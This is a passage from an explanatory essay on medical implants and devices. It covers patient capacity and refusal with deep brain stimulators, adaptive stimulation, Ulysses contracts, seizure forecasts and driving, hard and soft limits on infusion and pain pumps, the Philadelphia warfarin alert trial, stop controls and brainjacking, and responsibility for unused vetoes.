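If a patient with a stimulator lacks capacity, Meier and D'Sa would routinely switch it on or off at least once to see whether capacity returns, because the Mental Capacity Act requires all practicable steps to help a person decide. They recognize that some patients may think more clearly with the device on. In one of their imaginary cases, Margaret has epilepsy and can't reliably weigh a complex decision unless her stimulator is on. Once a stimulator is switched off, its effects can take a few hours to wear off, and some changes, such as scarring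 around the electrodes, are probably permanent.

A patient may also have capacity in both states but choose differently. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low, and she declines a difficult operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face the operation. They consider five ways to settle which choice should count:

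| Choice to follow | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The one made in her usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her settings may change later |
| The latest | She has had the most time and information | It may come from a state she is rarely in |
| The earliest | It often comes from her usual state | She has had the least time to think |
| One made after she reviews her reasons from the other state | She considers both sets of reasons | It takes a lot of time, and she still has to judge from one state or the other |
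| A redesigned treatment she accepts in both states | The conflict disappears | There may be no such treatment |

Meier and D'Sa don't recommend the same approach for every patient. When there is time, having Ruth review her reasons seems best, because it gives her information without taking the decision away from her. If her choices still differ between stimulator states, the law would follow her latest competent choice. She should then choose which state to make that decision in, since otherwise the doctor who schedules the last appointment could determine the answer. They stress that doctors may recommend these checks to a patient with capacity but may not require them. If she refuses to have her stimulator switched, she keeps the right to decide about her treatment.

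Kiener and Douglas would scrutinise some refusals more closely. They imagine Victor, a pianist with bipolar disorder whose mood implant has also dulled his passion for music. He decides to stop a drug that controls the tremor in his hands because he no longer cares about playing well. He passes the usual capacity tests, but the implant may have caused his indifference. Kiener and Douglas are inclined to think his doctors should withdraw the drug only after several discussions over time, or after weakening or pausing the implant while he decides. They concede that the doctors may not be able to treat him by force.

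The discussions would be good care, but requiring Victor to finish them first would be a temporary override. The requirement would have little effect with a drug he takes himself, because he could just stop taking it. It would restrict him much more with the implant, because he would have to wait for his doctors to turn it off. Doctors should offer to pause the implant and explain why, then act on his answer without long delays.

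The law does not always give patients even this much protection. Jonathan Pugh and his co-authors pointed out that the Mental Health Act of England and Wales, as it stood when they wrote, allowed doctors to perform deep brain stimulation without consent or independent approval. They recommended that a revised Act include specific rules for this treatment.

### Stimulators that adjust themselves

The Dutch patient's mania was obvious to the people around him. Adaptive deep brain stimulation, a closed-loop version of his treatment, can change the current from moment to moment, so an effect on mood or judgment might pass before anyone noticed it. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on such trials. Thirteen (57%) raised concerns about patients'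 autonomy and control over stimulation, and 15 (65%) about automatic adjustment and programming. The interviewers had asked specifically about automatic adjustment, so the percentages measure how often these subjects came up, not how serious the researchers thought they were. One researcher thought control was much less of a concern because trial patients could switch to conventional stimulation at any time.

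Another researcher worried that a device might mistake a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania, a milder form of mania, and change the stimulation so that her depression or obsessive-compulsive symptoms returned. Richter gives an example of the opposite error, in which an implant dampens a woman's grief at a funeral. He compares such a device to a smart home that is meant to detect an elderly person's fall but calls an ambulance when the grandchildren jump around, because its sensor works but has no information about the occasion.

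Better sensors may not solve this. Richter notes that clinical depression and normal sadness are hard to tell apart in the brain, and that psychiatrists have changed their criteria. Until 2013, the standard American diagnostic manual excluded bereavement from the diagnosis of major depression. Engineers therefore have no agreed boundary between grief and illness to program into the device.

The funeral also shows why a veto may be of little use for treatments that affect mood. The woman may not notice the pulse, and it may weaken the grief that would have made her object to it, so she needs a way to refuse beforehand. Richter suggests an off switch for certain situations, which the woman could use on the morning of the funeral, when she still knows how she wants to feel. A few hours without stimulation would be a small risk for many patients, but her doctor should warn her if her risk would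 be large.

Adaptive stimulation has begun to enter ordinary care for Parkinson's disease. SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025) reports that a patient at Amsterdam UMC received it in January 2025, and calls this the world's first use outside a study. The wedding and the funeral are mainly problems for psychiatric uses. Muñoz and colleagues say reliable brain signals are especially hard to find in those uses because there are often no visible symptoms to compare them with.

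### Binding a later self

A patient makes a Ulysses contract when, while she is well, she instructs her doctors to treat her later even if she refuses. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released.

Such an instruction deserves weight only if she had capacity when she gave it, understood the treatment and wasn't under pressure. It should specify when it applies and who decides whether that situation has arisen. She should be able to cancel it whenever she has capacity. The woman whose implant ignores presses during a seizure can easily meet these conditions, because the situation is brief and recognisable and she can change the setting the next day.

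The argument for the contract is that the patient's later refusal comes from her illness, not her considered view. That argument fails if she still has capacity when she refuses. Meier and D'Sa point out that under existing law a competent patient's earlier decision can't bind her, and that making it binding would require a new legal mechanism.

For example, a patient might tell her doctor in January never to let her switch off her implant, however tired of it she becomes. In June, she might be tired of it but thinking clearly, and ask to have it switched off. Her doctor should remind her of what she said in January and ask what has changed. But her June decision should prevail, partly because she now knows what it is like to live with the device for five months.

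A patient's refusal can matter even when she lacks capacity. She may be in pain, or frightened in a way she didn't foresee when she signed the contract. Forcing treatment on her can also do harm that she never agreed to. So doctors should ask whether the contract covers what is happening, and whether they could achieve its purpose more gently.

Richter accepts advance instructions for patients who can no longer decide, but he would not enforce them against a patient whose personality has changed. Suppose a patient says before surgery that doctors should remove her implant if her personality changes badly, and then it does, but she now wants to keep the implant. Richter considers removal far too intrusive, even though she asked for it in advance.

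He is right if she still has capacity, and the experiences of people who have lost an implant support his caution. Vooijs and colleagues describe a participant in a depression trial who felt that removal would take away the treatment keeping her alive. Another patient, with a seizure-prediction implant, was confused, disoriented and anxious after its removal. These are individual accounts, and only 12 of the 100 publications in the review touched on autonomy, so nobody knows how common such reactions are.

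Kiener and Douglas suggest a milder kind of advance agreement, called meta-consent. Before receiving an implant, the patient says how doctors should handle her continued consent to it. The idea could also cover withdrawals of consent. Victor might have asked his doctors to pause the implant before accepting any decision that would end his piano playing. This would bind him to a procedure but leave the outcome open, so it is much easier to justify than an agreement that fixes the outcome in advance.

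An expiry date would be another safeguard. The Dutch patient's choice of the psychiatric ward resembled a Ulysses contract, since he agreed to a commitment that he might resist once he was manic. He and his doctors could have agreed that they would reduce the stimulation at set intervals and ask him whether he still preferred the ward. Each check would have left him briefly bedridden, so he should have had a say in how often they happened.

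### Danger to other people

A driver who has a seizure can kill someone else, and her capacity to decide for herself doesn't entitle her to impose that risk. Licensing authorities already restrict people with epilepsy, commonly by requiring a seizure-free period before they may drive. A device that forecasts seizures could also warn the driver, report to a doctor or the authorities, or physically block use of the car.

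How much a forecast adds depends on how often the driver has seizures. The table uses average device performance from Kiral-Kornek and colleagues' reanalysis, in which the red light was on 27% of the time and caught 69% of seizures. It assumes that the device works equally well for both drivers and that a seizure is as likely at the wheel as anywhere else.

| Driver | Half-hour drives per seizure, any time | Under a red light | Without a red light |
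|---|---|---|---|
| Three seizures in 30 days | 480 | 188 | 1,130 |
| One seizure in two years | 35,000 | 13,700 | 82,500 |

The first driver shouldn't drive at all, whatever the light shows. The second might meet the ordinary rules. If a red light stopped her car from starting, it would block about 13,700 drives for each seizure at the wheel it prevented, and the car would be out of use more than a quarter of the time. That restriction is too great for so small a reduction in risk. A warning burdens her much less, because she can ask for a lift or postpone a journey that isn't urgent, and the device is already accurate enough to justify one.

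A much better forecast could justify a block. If the light were red only 1% of the time and 69% of her seizures still happened while it was red, the car would prevent one seizure at the wheel for about every 500 drives it blocked, and she would lose the use of it for about 15 minutes a day on average. Researchers would first have to show this accuracy in people with rare seizures, using forecasts made in advance. The block should also apply only to a parked car, because stopping a moving one on the basis of a forecast could itself cause a crash. But if the device detects a seizure while she is driving, she may no longer be able to steer, so a car that can pull over safely should do so without asking her.

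A report needs stronger evidence than a warning because it can make someone lose her licence for months. A red light shows only that a seizure has become more likely, which is a poor basis for reporting anyone. A recording of an actual seizure is better evidence, and the NeuroVista trial showed that patients may not know about all their seizures. Since recordings can also include activity that doesn't impair driving, a doctor should review them with the patient before anyone makes a report.

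Automatic reports could even make the roads more dangerous, because patients who fear losing their licences might refuse an implant or switch it off, and then have more seizures or get no warning of them. A researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues wondered whether stored brain data could become evidence in lawsuits. Patients should know before surgery who can see their recordings and what could lead to a report.

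The danger to others justifies only restricting a competent woman's driving. It doesn't justify stimulating her brain against her will, because keeping her off the road removes the danger and leaves her free to refuse the treatment.

### Implants and nudges

An implant can also make refusal difficult without blocking it, for instance by creating an urge that is hard to resist. Kiener and Douglas draw on the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, such as placing salad prominently in a cafeteria. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, required that people be able to avoid a nudge with little effort or expense, and many philosophers consider this necessary for respecting autonomy. Implants also influence people's minds and decisions, so one could argue that they should be equally easy to resist.

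Kiener and Douglas test this argument on seizure control. It fits Maria, an imagined journalist who can easily block each pulse through an app, and whose seizures fall from one a week to one or two a year. But Maya, who chose treatment without warnings because they terrified her, can't resist individual pulses, and Kiener and Douglas think the treatment may still increase her autonomy. They conclude that resistibility is a "good, but imperfect proxy". An influence that is hard to resist may threaten autonomy, but whether it does depends on the rest of the case.

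Kiener and Douglas's most difficult example is Alex, the student whose implant makes him want to rest when his seizure risk rises. Robert Noggle argues that influences can be manipulative when they make something seem more important than it is. Kiener and Douglas reply that Alex does care about his health, so the urge to rest doesn't distort his priorities. Luc Bovens objects to influences that get a person to act on something other than the reasons that would justify the action. Kiener and Douglas answer that Alex's urge tends to come when he has a good reason to rest. They compare the implant to a guardrail that keeps him on a path he has chosen.

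The comparison with nudges fits Alex better than Maya. A pulse that stops a seizure without any noticeable effect doesn't steer a choice, and the seizure would have left Maya unable to choose anything for a while. She loses little by being unable to resist that pulse, as long as she can stop the treatment as a whole. Alex's implant does steer a choice, so he should be able to recognise the urge, know where it comes from and keep studying if he has an exam in the morning. The guardrail defence also assumes the implant is usually right. If it raised as many false alarms as NeuroVista's device, it would often make him give up an evening's work for nothing.

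Giving patients easy control of a device can also cause problems. Kiener and Douglas imagine a patient, Daniel, who finds a setting that makes him profoundly calm and keeps increasing the stimulation until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. Some researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed would limit patients' control for this reason when a stimulator acts on the brain's reward circuit, as it can in treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They were more willing to let patients with tremor adjust their own settings.

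Limiting how much stimulation Daniel can have doesn't overrule a refusal, because his right to refuse treatment doesn't entitle him to as much as he asks for. His implant can therefore have a maximum setting that only his doctor can raise, while he remains free to turn the stimulation down or off.

Vooijs and colleagues describe a harder case of this kind, a woman whose stimulator did nothing for her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her noticeably happier. She asked her doctors to leave it on. She had no more right than Daniel to demand a treatment, but switching it off would have taken away a benefit she already had. Her doctors would need a better reason to switch it off than that they hadn't set out to make her happier.

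## Building limits, vetoes and stop controls

An implant for someone like Daniel, who kept turning up his stimulation, needs both a stop control and an upper limit. A patient who can't find the stop button in time has no real veto, and the limit does little if a nurse can bypass it with the same key she presses all day.

### How firm a limit should be

A soft limit is a warning that the user can override, often with one press. A hard limit prevents the device from carrying out the instruction as given. A conditional limit lets the user proceed after giving an accepted reason or getting a second person to agree.

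*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* treats the conditional limit as a type of hard stop, because the user has to do something substantial before continuing, such as consulting a pharmacist. But the difference between a conditional limit and an absolute one matters to a doctor who needs an unusual dose at night, because a conditional limit lets her proceed if she can reach someone to consult.

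Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, advise designers to use the least assertive technology that works and to defer to people. A designer following that advice would start with a soft limit and need a reason for anything firmer. Clinicians seem to accept serious danger as one such reason. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* includes interviews with 15 clinicians who receive such alerts at a Boston hospital, one of whom said that for more serious problems "having false positives is tolerable".

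### Limits on hospital infusion pumps

Many hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, have both soft and hard dose limits. The nurse chooses a drug from the pump's library and enters the dose, and the software compares it with the limits the hospital has set for that drug and type of ward. *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, explains that a nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit. At a hard limit, the nurse has to change the dose or run the pump outside the library, as a "basic infusion" without dose checks.

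Some mistakes justify a hard limit because the warning is easy to misread. Suppose a nurse wants to give 10 mg of a drug an hour from a bag that contains 2 mg per millilitre, but enters the concentration as 1 mg per millilitre. The pump will run at 10 millilitres an hour and deliver 20 mg an hour, twice the intended dose. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* warns that a nurse may dismiss a soft "low concentration" alert because it sounds harmless, even though it can signal an overdose.

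Nurses override most soft limits. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of about 1.26 million soft-limit alerts. They also overrode 97.8% of alerts about sudden changes in rate, which were more numerous. Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, suggest that many of these alerts come from expected changes, such as a nurse adjusting a dose to the patient's response.

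In the same data, hard limits account for 68% of "good catches", the researchers' term for alerts that led staff to reprogram the pump. This makes hard limits look much more effective, but the researchers count every hard-limit alert as a good catch because staff can't confirm the dose and carry on. The records don't show whether the original dose would have harmed anyone.

They also don't show how often staff bypassed the limit. Staff ran 542,051 infusions, about 4% of the total, in basic mode, compared with 289,650 hard-limit alerts. Some of those infusions may have followed a refusal, and others may have involved a drug that wasn't in the library. A nurse who leaves the library to get past one limit also loses the library's other checks on that infusion, so a badly chosen hard limit can leave a patient less protected than a soft one. The Joint Commission recommends pumps that clearly show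 when they are running outside the library. It also recommends that hospitals track how often staff bypass the library and encourage staff to report the conditions that lead them to do so.

### Lockouts on pain pumps

A patient-controlled pain pump places a hard limit on the doses a patient can give herself. According to *Time-dependent analysis of dosage delivery information for patient-controlled analgesia services*, staff set the dose for each press, the lockout between doses and any total dose limit before she uses it. They can also program a larger first dose and a continuous background infusion. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives typical lockouts of 6 to 10 minutes, with limits on the total dose over one to four hours.

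The lockout spaces out the doses, while the total limit caps how much a patient can receive over several hours and could leave her in pain for a long time. If each press delivers 1 mg of morphine and the lockout is 6 minutes, a patient could receive 10 mg in an hour. With a limit of 20 mg in any four hours, a patient who pressed at every opportunity would reach the limit in just under two hours, then get no more morphine for about two hours.

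A lockout should ideally be long enough for the patient to feel one dose before she can take another. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* says the common 6-minute setting is based on opioids starting to work after about 5 minutes, although their effect peaks after 7 to 15. A 10-minute lockout should therefore be safer. But earlier studies found that lockout length made little or no difference to pain relief or side effects, so timing alone doesn't justify a longer wait.

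Refused presses can alert staff to a problem. If a patient presses 24 times and receives ten doses, her ratio of requests to doses is 2.4. *A practical guide to acute pain management in children* gives 1 as the ideal and says that a ratio above 2 may mean that pain control is inadequate, the settings are too low or the patient has misunderstood the button. Staff have to ask her which it is. A display showing when the next dose will be available would help her decide whether to wait or call a nurse.

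Another of the pump's safeguards depends on the patient pressing the button herself. If she becomes too drowsy to press it, she stops receiving extra doses, but they can continue if a relative presses it for her. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* says that patients must be able to understand the pump and press the button themselves, which rules out people with delirium or dementia.

Young children often can't press the button themselves, so hospitals sometimes let a nurse or parent press it for them. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* describes a review of 10,079 such children, of whom 39, or about one in 260, had a serious event that required resuscitation and a drug to reverse the opioid. None died, but 13 of the 39 were babies under three months old. A smaller study found few problems, but everyone who took part had extensive training first.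 Pressing for someone else can be reasonably safe, but it removes the safeguard that a drowsy patient stops pressing, so the person who presses needs to know when not to.

### A drug alert that was almost impossible to pass

The best-known test of a firm limit on doctors took place at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. Brian Strom and colleagues wanted to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination makes bleeding much more likely. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to either a new computer alert or the existing practice, a phone call from a pharmacist (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

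The alert was a very firm but conditional limit. It blocked the order and told the prescriber that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Prescribers could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

Strom and Schinnar counted an alert as successful if the prescriber didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded. In the control group, computers recorded when an alert would have appeared but didn't show it, and 13.5% of those 148 unshown alerts met the same standard. They say that the alert made prescribers 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The alert roughly halved the reorder rate, from 86.5% in the control group to about 43%. That is still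 a very large effect for a message on a screen, although it weakened after the first three months.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the alert group had gone without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. The 194 alerts concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of the four was harmed. Before the trial, the same board had been confident enough in the alert to question whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group.

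The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the researchers hadn't reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled, so the benefit is unknown. The main measure could also hide the harm, because it would count a case as a success even if the doctor gave up on a drug the patient needed.

The message's wording may have contributed to the delays. The message included instructions for getting the antibiotic urgently, but its instructions for a doctor ordering warfarin were to stop the antibiotic first, and they didn't cover patients who needed both drugs.

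### What the trial means for other refusals

A firm limit works because people obey it, but they also obey it when it is wrong. A doctor who knows better can override a mistaken soft limit in a second, whereas a mistaken hard limit dictates the patient's treatment. The designer of a hard limit therefore needs to be nearly certain that it has no good exceptions, or provide a quick way to override it for each one. An order is a better candidate for a hard limit when delaying it won't harm the patient, as when isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, is ordered for someone who is pregnant.

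Later research supports alerts in general more clearly than it supports hard stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. The weaker, non-randomised studies found a benefit more often (50 of 56) than the randomised trials did (eight of 13). Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of those found a benefit, and one found more surgical infections, at a rate its authors considered acceptable. Bell and colleagues list the Philadelphia trial as having unintended consequences without a detrimental outcome. Their review doesn't compare hard limits with soft ones. However, all four studies of passive alerts, which need no response, found better prescribing, though none was randomised.

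When a device blocks a request from a patient at home, she is in a weaker position than the Philadelphia doctors because she may have no pharmacist to call and may not know there is a way past the limit. If a device can block something she might urgently need, its maker should provide a person she can reach at any hour. The maker should also record what happened to people after a request was blocked, since a log of blocked requests alone would have made the Philadelphia alert look like a success.

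### A defibrillator that refuses to shock

The automated external defibrillator, found in many airports and offices, has a hard limit that few people object to. A bystander sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. If it finds one that a shock could correct, it charges and, in most models, tells the bystander to press a button. The bystander can withhold the shock by not pressing it, but if the device finds no such rhythm, pressing the button does nothing.

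Since 1997, the American Heart Association has recommended that automated external defibrillators detect more than 90% of cases of ventricular fibrillation and withhold a shock from more than 99% of people with a normal rhythm. This standard tolerates more missed shocks than needless ones. A missed shock can be fatal, but the device analyses the rhythm again, usually about two minutes later, and prompts the bystander to continue chest compressions in the meantime. If each analysis independently missed 10% of cases, two in a row would miss 1%. In practice, a loose pad could make both analyses fail, and every delay lowers the chance of survival.

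The bystander loses very little by being unable to order a shock, because she can't read a heart rhythm and has no other basis for the decision. Some defibrillators for professionals have a manual mode, which lets someone who can read a rhythm decide. The Philadelphia alert blocked orders from people who often had more information about the patient than the computer did, and the orders stayed blocked unless those people took further action.

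### An insulin pump without manual doses

The iLet, a US insulin pump, gives its user less control. She enters her body weight to start it, and the algorithm works out all the doses from her glucose readings. At meals she enters only whether the meal is her usual size, larger or smaller. She can choose among a few glucose targets, but she can't set a background rate or give herself an extra dose when her glucose is high.

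In the iLet's main trial, published in 2022, researchers randomly assigned 219 people with type 1 diabetes to the pump and 107 to their usual treatment for 13 weeks. Average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% without it. Severe low glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times without it, a difference chance could explain.

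These results show that many people can do well without choosing their own doses. They don't show that removing the choice caused the benefit, because the comparison group used a mix of injections, ordinary pumps and automated ones. A fairer test would give everyone the same algorithm and let half add manual doses. The closest evidence so far comes from the diabetes app whose users changed about a third of its suggested doses, with no visible effect on their glucose.

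Other automated pumps, such as the Omnipod 5 and Tandem's pumps with Control-IQ, adjust insulin but let the user enter carbohydrates and change the suggested meal dose. They suit people who understand their own needs and want to act on them. Someone who already keeps her HbA1c at 6.5% by careful dosing has little reason to switch to the iLet, whose users averaged 7.3%. Someone exhausted by counting carbohydrates may want the iLet mainly because it requires fewer decisions.

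An iLet user who wants more insulin than the algorithm gives can still inject it with a pen. The pump can't detect the injection and may give more insulin on top of it, so her glucose could fall dangerously low. Like the nurse who leaves the drug library, she can get around the refusal only by giving up some protection. If users often inject this way, the maker should consider adding a limited manual dose that the algorithm can account for.

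### Stopping a stimulator

Some nerve and brain stimulators come with a magnet that patients can use without a screen or password. Holding the magnet over the implant stops stimulation in both LivaNova's vagus nerve stimulator and the RNS System, and the normal program resumes when the patient takes the magnet away. A brief pass over the chest triggers an extra dose of stimulation from LivaNova's device, while a brief pass over the RNS implant makes it save a recording.

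This automatic return protects a patient who might forget to restart her treatment. But a magnet is a poor way to refuse treatment permanently, since she would have to keep it strapped to her body until her next appointment. Deep brain stimulators usually come with a handheld programmer instead. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) explain in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* that patients can use it to change settings within a range the clinician has fixed. If the patient switches stimulation off, it normally stays off until someone turns it on again. That respects a refusal better, but someone with Parkinson's disease could become too stiff to work the programmer.

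A device could offer both a pause, after which treatment restarts automatically, and an off switch, which stops treatment until someone turns it back on. The patient should know which one she is using. Restarting after an hour is helpful if she wanted to give a speech, but it overrides her if she meant to end the treatment.

Simple controls are also easy to use by accident. Household magnets and shop security gates sometimes switched off older deep brain stimulators, which had a magnetic switch inside. Requiring a longer hold would prevent some accidents but make the control slower in an emergency. A better safeguard is feedback, such as a vibration or a message that stimulation has stopped. Shneiderman recommends that devices acknowledge every user action and make actions reversible where possible.

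An undo option can spare people from approving every step. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026), 53 people tried a home system that recognised their medicines and recorded when they took them. One version asked for confirmation before each entry, another made the entry and offered an undo button, and a third did everything automatically. The automatic version interrupted people least, but they rated it lower for trust, autonomy and dignity. Participants preferred a system that saved effort while letting them correct it. However, the undo button only changed a record, and a dose of insulin can't be taken back once it has been given. You and Zhou suggest undo for routine actions with serious consequences, and confirmation beforehand for serious actions that are rare.

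### After the stop

Stopping isn't always the safest thing a device can do. When a seizure stimulator stops, the patient returns to her untreated risk of seizures, which may be acceptable for an hour. If an infusion pump stops delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, she could die within minutes. The designer has to choose each device's safe state, which is what it does when a person stops the automatic control or a sensor fails. The device might deliver nothing, continue at the last safe rate or return to a fixed program.

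An insulin pump's fallback when it loses its glucose signal affects how much manual control the user has. A pump with Control-IQ can return to the background rate that the user and her doctor programmed. The iLet has no such rate, so it relies on what it has learned about her needs and asks her for finger-prick readings. Both pumps keep delivering insulin, but only the Control-IQ user falls back on settings she knows and can change.

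The device may also need to hand control to a person. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* breaks this into when to hand over, to whom, what information to pass on and how. Its example is an automated insulin pump in intensive care that predicts it will soon be unable to control a patient's glucose. The pump sounds an alarm, puts an alert on the patient's record and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason for the handover, how much insulin the pump has given and what it predicts will happen next.

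When a pump needs a nurse to take over, it must alert the nurse early enough and should keep delivering a safe dose until the nurse confirms the handover. Nurses sometimes take more than an hour to answer an alarm, as on the Philadelphia children's ward, so a pump that hands over control ten minutes before a crisis would sometimes leave nobody in charge.

People also need to know that an automatic system exists before they can take over from it. Shneiderman describes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic system that they left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual control. A patient whose implant works silently could face a similar problem unless her doctors show her the stop control and let her practise with it before she needs it.

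### Helpers and strangers

Emergency staff may have to stop a device when the patient can't tell them how. Placing a magnet over most implanted defibrillators prevents shocks, usually without affecting pacing. Paramedics can therefore stop a faulty device from repeatedly shocking a conscious patient, and normal protection returns when they remove the magnet. Some models respond differently, so patients should carry a card that identifies their model.

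People may start to use an emergency control routinely. Many hospitals keep drugs in locked cabinets with an override that lets nurses take a medicine urgently before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) includes an article that links frequent overrides in non-emergencies to medication errors. A hospital whose nurses use the override every day should check whether ordinary access is too slow before restricting the override.

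A stranger can also use any control that a helper can use without a password. Pugh and colleagues call unauthorised control of someone's brain implant "brainjacking". An attacker who knows nothing about the patient might switch off her stimulator or damage brain tissue by overstimulating it. One who knows her condition and settings could cause pain, worsen her movement or alter her emotions. In 2018, they knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator, but there were documented attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers.

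The person who takes control may also be a well-meaning relative. Pugh and colleagues imagine Betty, who has a stimulator for severe anorexia and no longer wants it because she sees the illness as part of who she is. Her worried parents wonder whether they could take over the device. Pugh and colleagues argue that unauthorised control could sometimes increase certain aspects of a person's autonomy. Even if it did so for Betty, her parents would be secretly overriding her refusal, and nobody would have assessed her capacity. A carer's access should therefore cover only what the patient has agreed to, and the patient should be able to withdraw it.

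Designers can reduce the conflict between access and security by protecting each control separately. Anyone close enough to hold a magnet over the device can be allowed to stop it for a short time, since a stranger would have to stay next to the patient to do so. Raising the stimulation or changing its limits should require a clinician's authorisation. The limits should be stored in the implant, so that someone who steals the patient's programmer can't exceed them. The device should notify the patient of every change and record it.

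A stop control that needs no password carries some risk, because stopping a defibrillator for even a minute could kill a patient whose heart needed a shock in that minute. But emergencies are routine and attacks on implants appear to be very rare, so a password that kept paramedics out would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. Controls that work over the internet need stricter protection, since an attacker could reach many patients at once from anywhere.

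| Design choice | What favours it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | Users often have good reasons that the device can't detect | They pass nearly every warning, including the important ones |
| Conditional limit | Good exceptions exist, and someone can approve them quickly | Treatment is late, or users enter the same reason every time |
| Hard limit | The instruction is almost never right, and refusing it does little harm | Users go around the device, or patients miss treatment they need |
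| Lockout on repeat doses | A second dose too soon is dangerous | A patient presses more than twice for each dose she receives |
| No manual dosing | The algorithm does well and the user wants fewer decisions | Users take extra doses that the device can't count |
| Pause that ends by itself | The patient may forget to restart a treatment she wants | She pauses it again and again |
| Stop that lasts | The patient is refusing the treatment | She finds it off without having meant to stop it |
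| Emergency access without a password | Helpers may have only minutes | People use it routinely, or nobody can explain a use |

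## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

A stop control lets a patient prevent harm, so after an accident someone may ask why she didn't use it. Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that a patient's responsibility increases with her control, so a patient who ignores a device's red warning light may be responsible for what follows, while one whose implant acts without alerting her is responsible only for having agreed to it.

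They also argue that if a patient who could consent doesn't get the information she needs to do so, she hasn't consented to the treatment. That is a good reason to tell every patient how her implant works and how often it fails, but it doesn't justify announcing every pulse to someone like Maya, who understood the treatment and chose not to hear about each one.

### The tenth warning

Suppose a woman with epilepsy has had nine red lights from her seizure-warning device in a month. She got off her bicycle for the first few and ignored the rest, and no seizure followed any of them. She ignores the tenth too, has a seizure and rides into a pedestrian.

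Whether she was careless depends partly on what she could reasonably believe about the tenth light. If her doctor had told her that one red light in five comes before a seizure, nine false ones in a row would be unremarkable, since that would happen about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The tenth light would still have a 20% chance of preceding a seizure. If nobody had told her the rate, the nine false lights would be her only evidence. A standard rule for estimating a chance from so few cases adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 11, or about 9%. Either figure is high enough to justify getting off a bicycle on a crowded path, but not leaving a desk.

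She bears some of the blame if she knew the odds and could easily have stopped. But if she ignored the ninth light on the same crowded path, she was just as careless then, and nobody was hurt only because that light was a false alarm. It would be fairer to judge her by how she usually responded to red lights than by the one time someone was hurt. She might have always stopped near other people and kept riding only when the path was empty, and then someone stepped out unexpectedly.

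The burden of obeying the device also matters. With a light that is red 27% of the time, she would have to stay off her bicycle for more than six hours a day on average. The manufacturer could also have foreseen that she would stop responding, because people tend to respond to fewer alarms when most are false.

Someone should have checked the device after nine false red lights. If the manufacturer had said that half of all red lights come before a seizure, the chance of nine false ones in a row would be 1 in 512, so the device would probably not be working as described. A clinic that receives the recordings is better placed to notice this than the patient.

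### A veto that exists only on paper

Sterz and colleagues treat three of their conditions for effective oversight (power, knowledge and self-control) as the conditions for moral responsibility too. They warn against treating this as a legal definition, but it is a useful test of Kellmeyer and colleagues' claim. Being in the loop adds to a patient's responsibility only when she meets all three conditions. A patient having a seizure lacks self-control, even if the stop button works perfectly.

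A person may also have what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to let her change anything, such as a broken stop button. They add that someone who has only a split second to override a system may be unable to press the button in time.

For example, an implant might send a message to the patient's phone three seconds before each pulse and let her cancel it. Her phone is usually in her bag, so she rarely sees the message in time. After a year, the log contains thousands of entries reading "no objection". If a pulse then makes her dizzy and she falls, the manufacturer could use the log to argue that she was responsible because she had allowed the pulse, even though she had little real chance to cancel it.

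A manufacturer can test whether patients are able to use a veto by sending harmless test messages at unpredictable times and counting how many patients cancel in time. If only three in a hundred can, nobody should treat silence as agreement or blame the other 97. The button may still be worth keeping for the three who can use it, and keeping it doesn't have to give patients a duty to stop the device.

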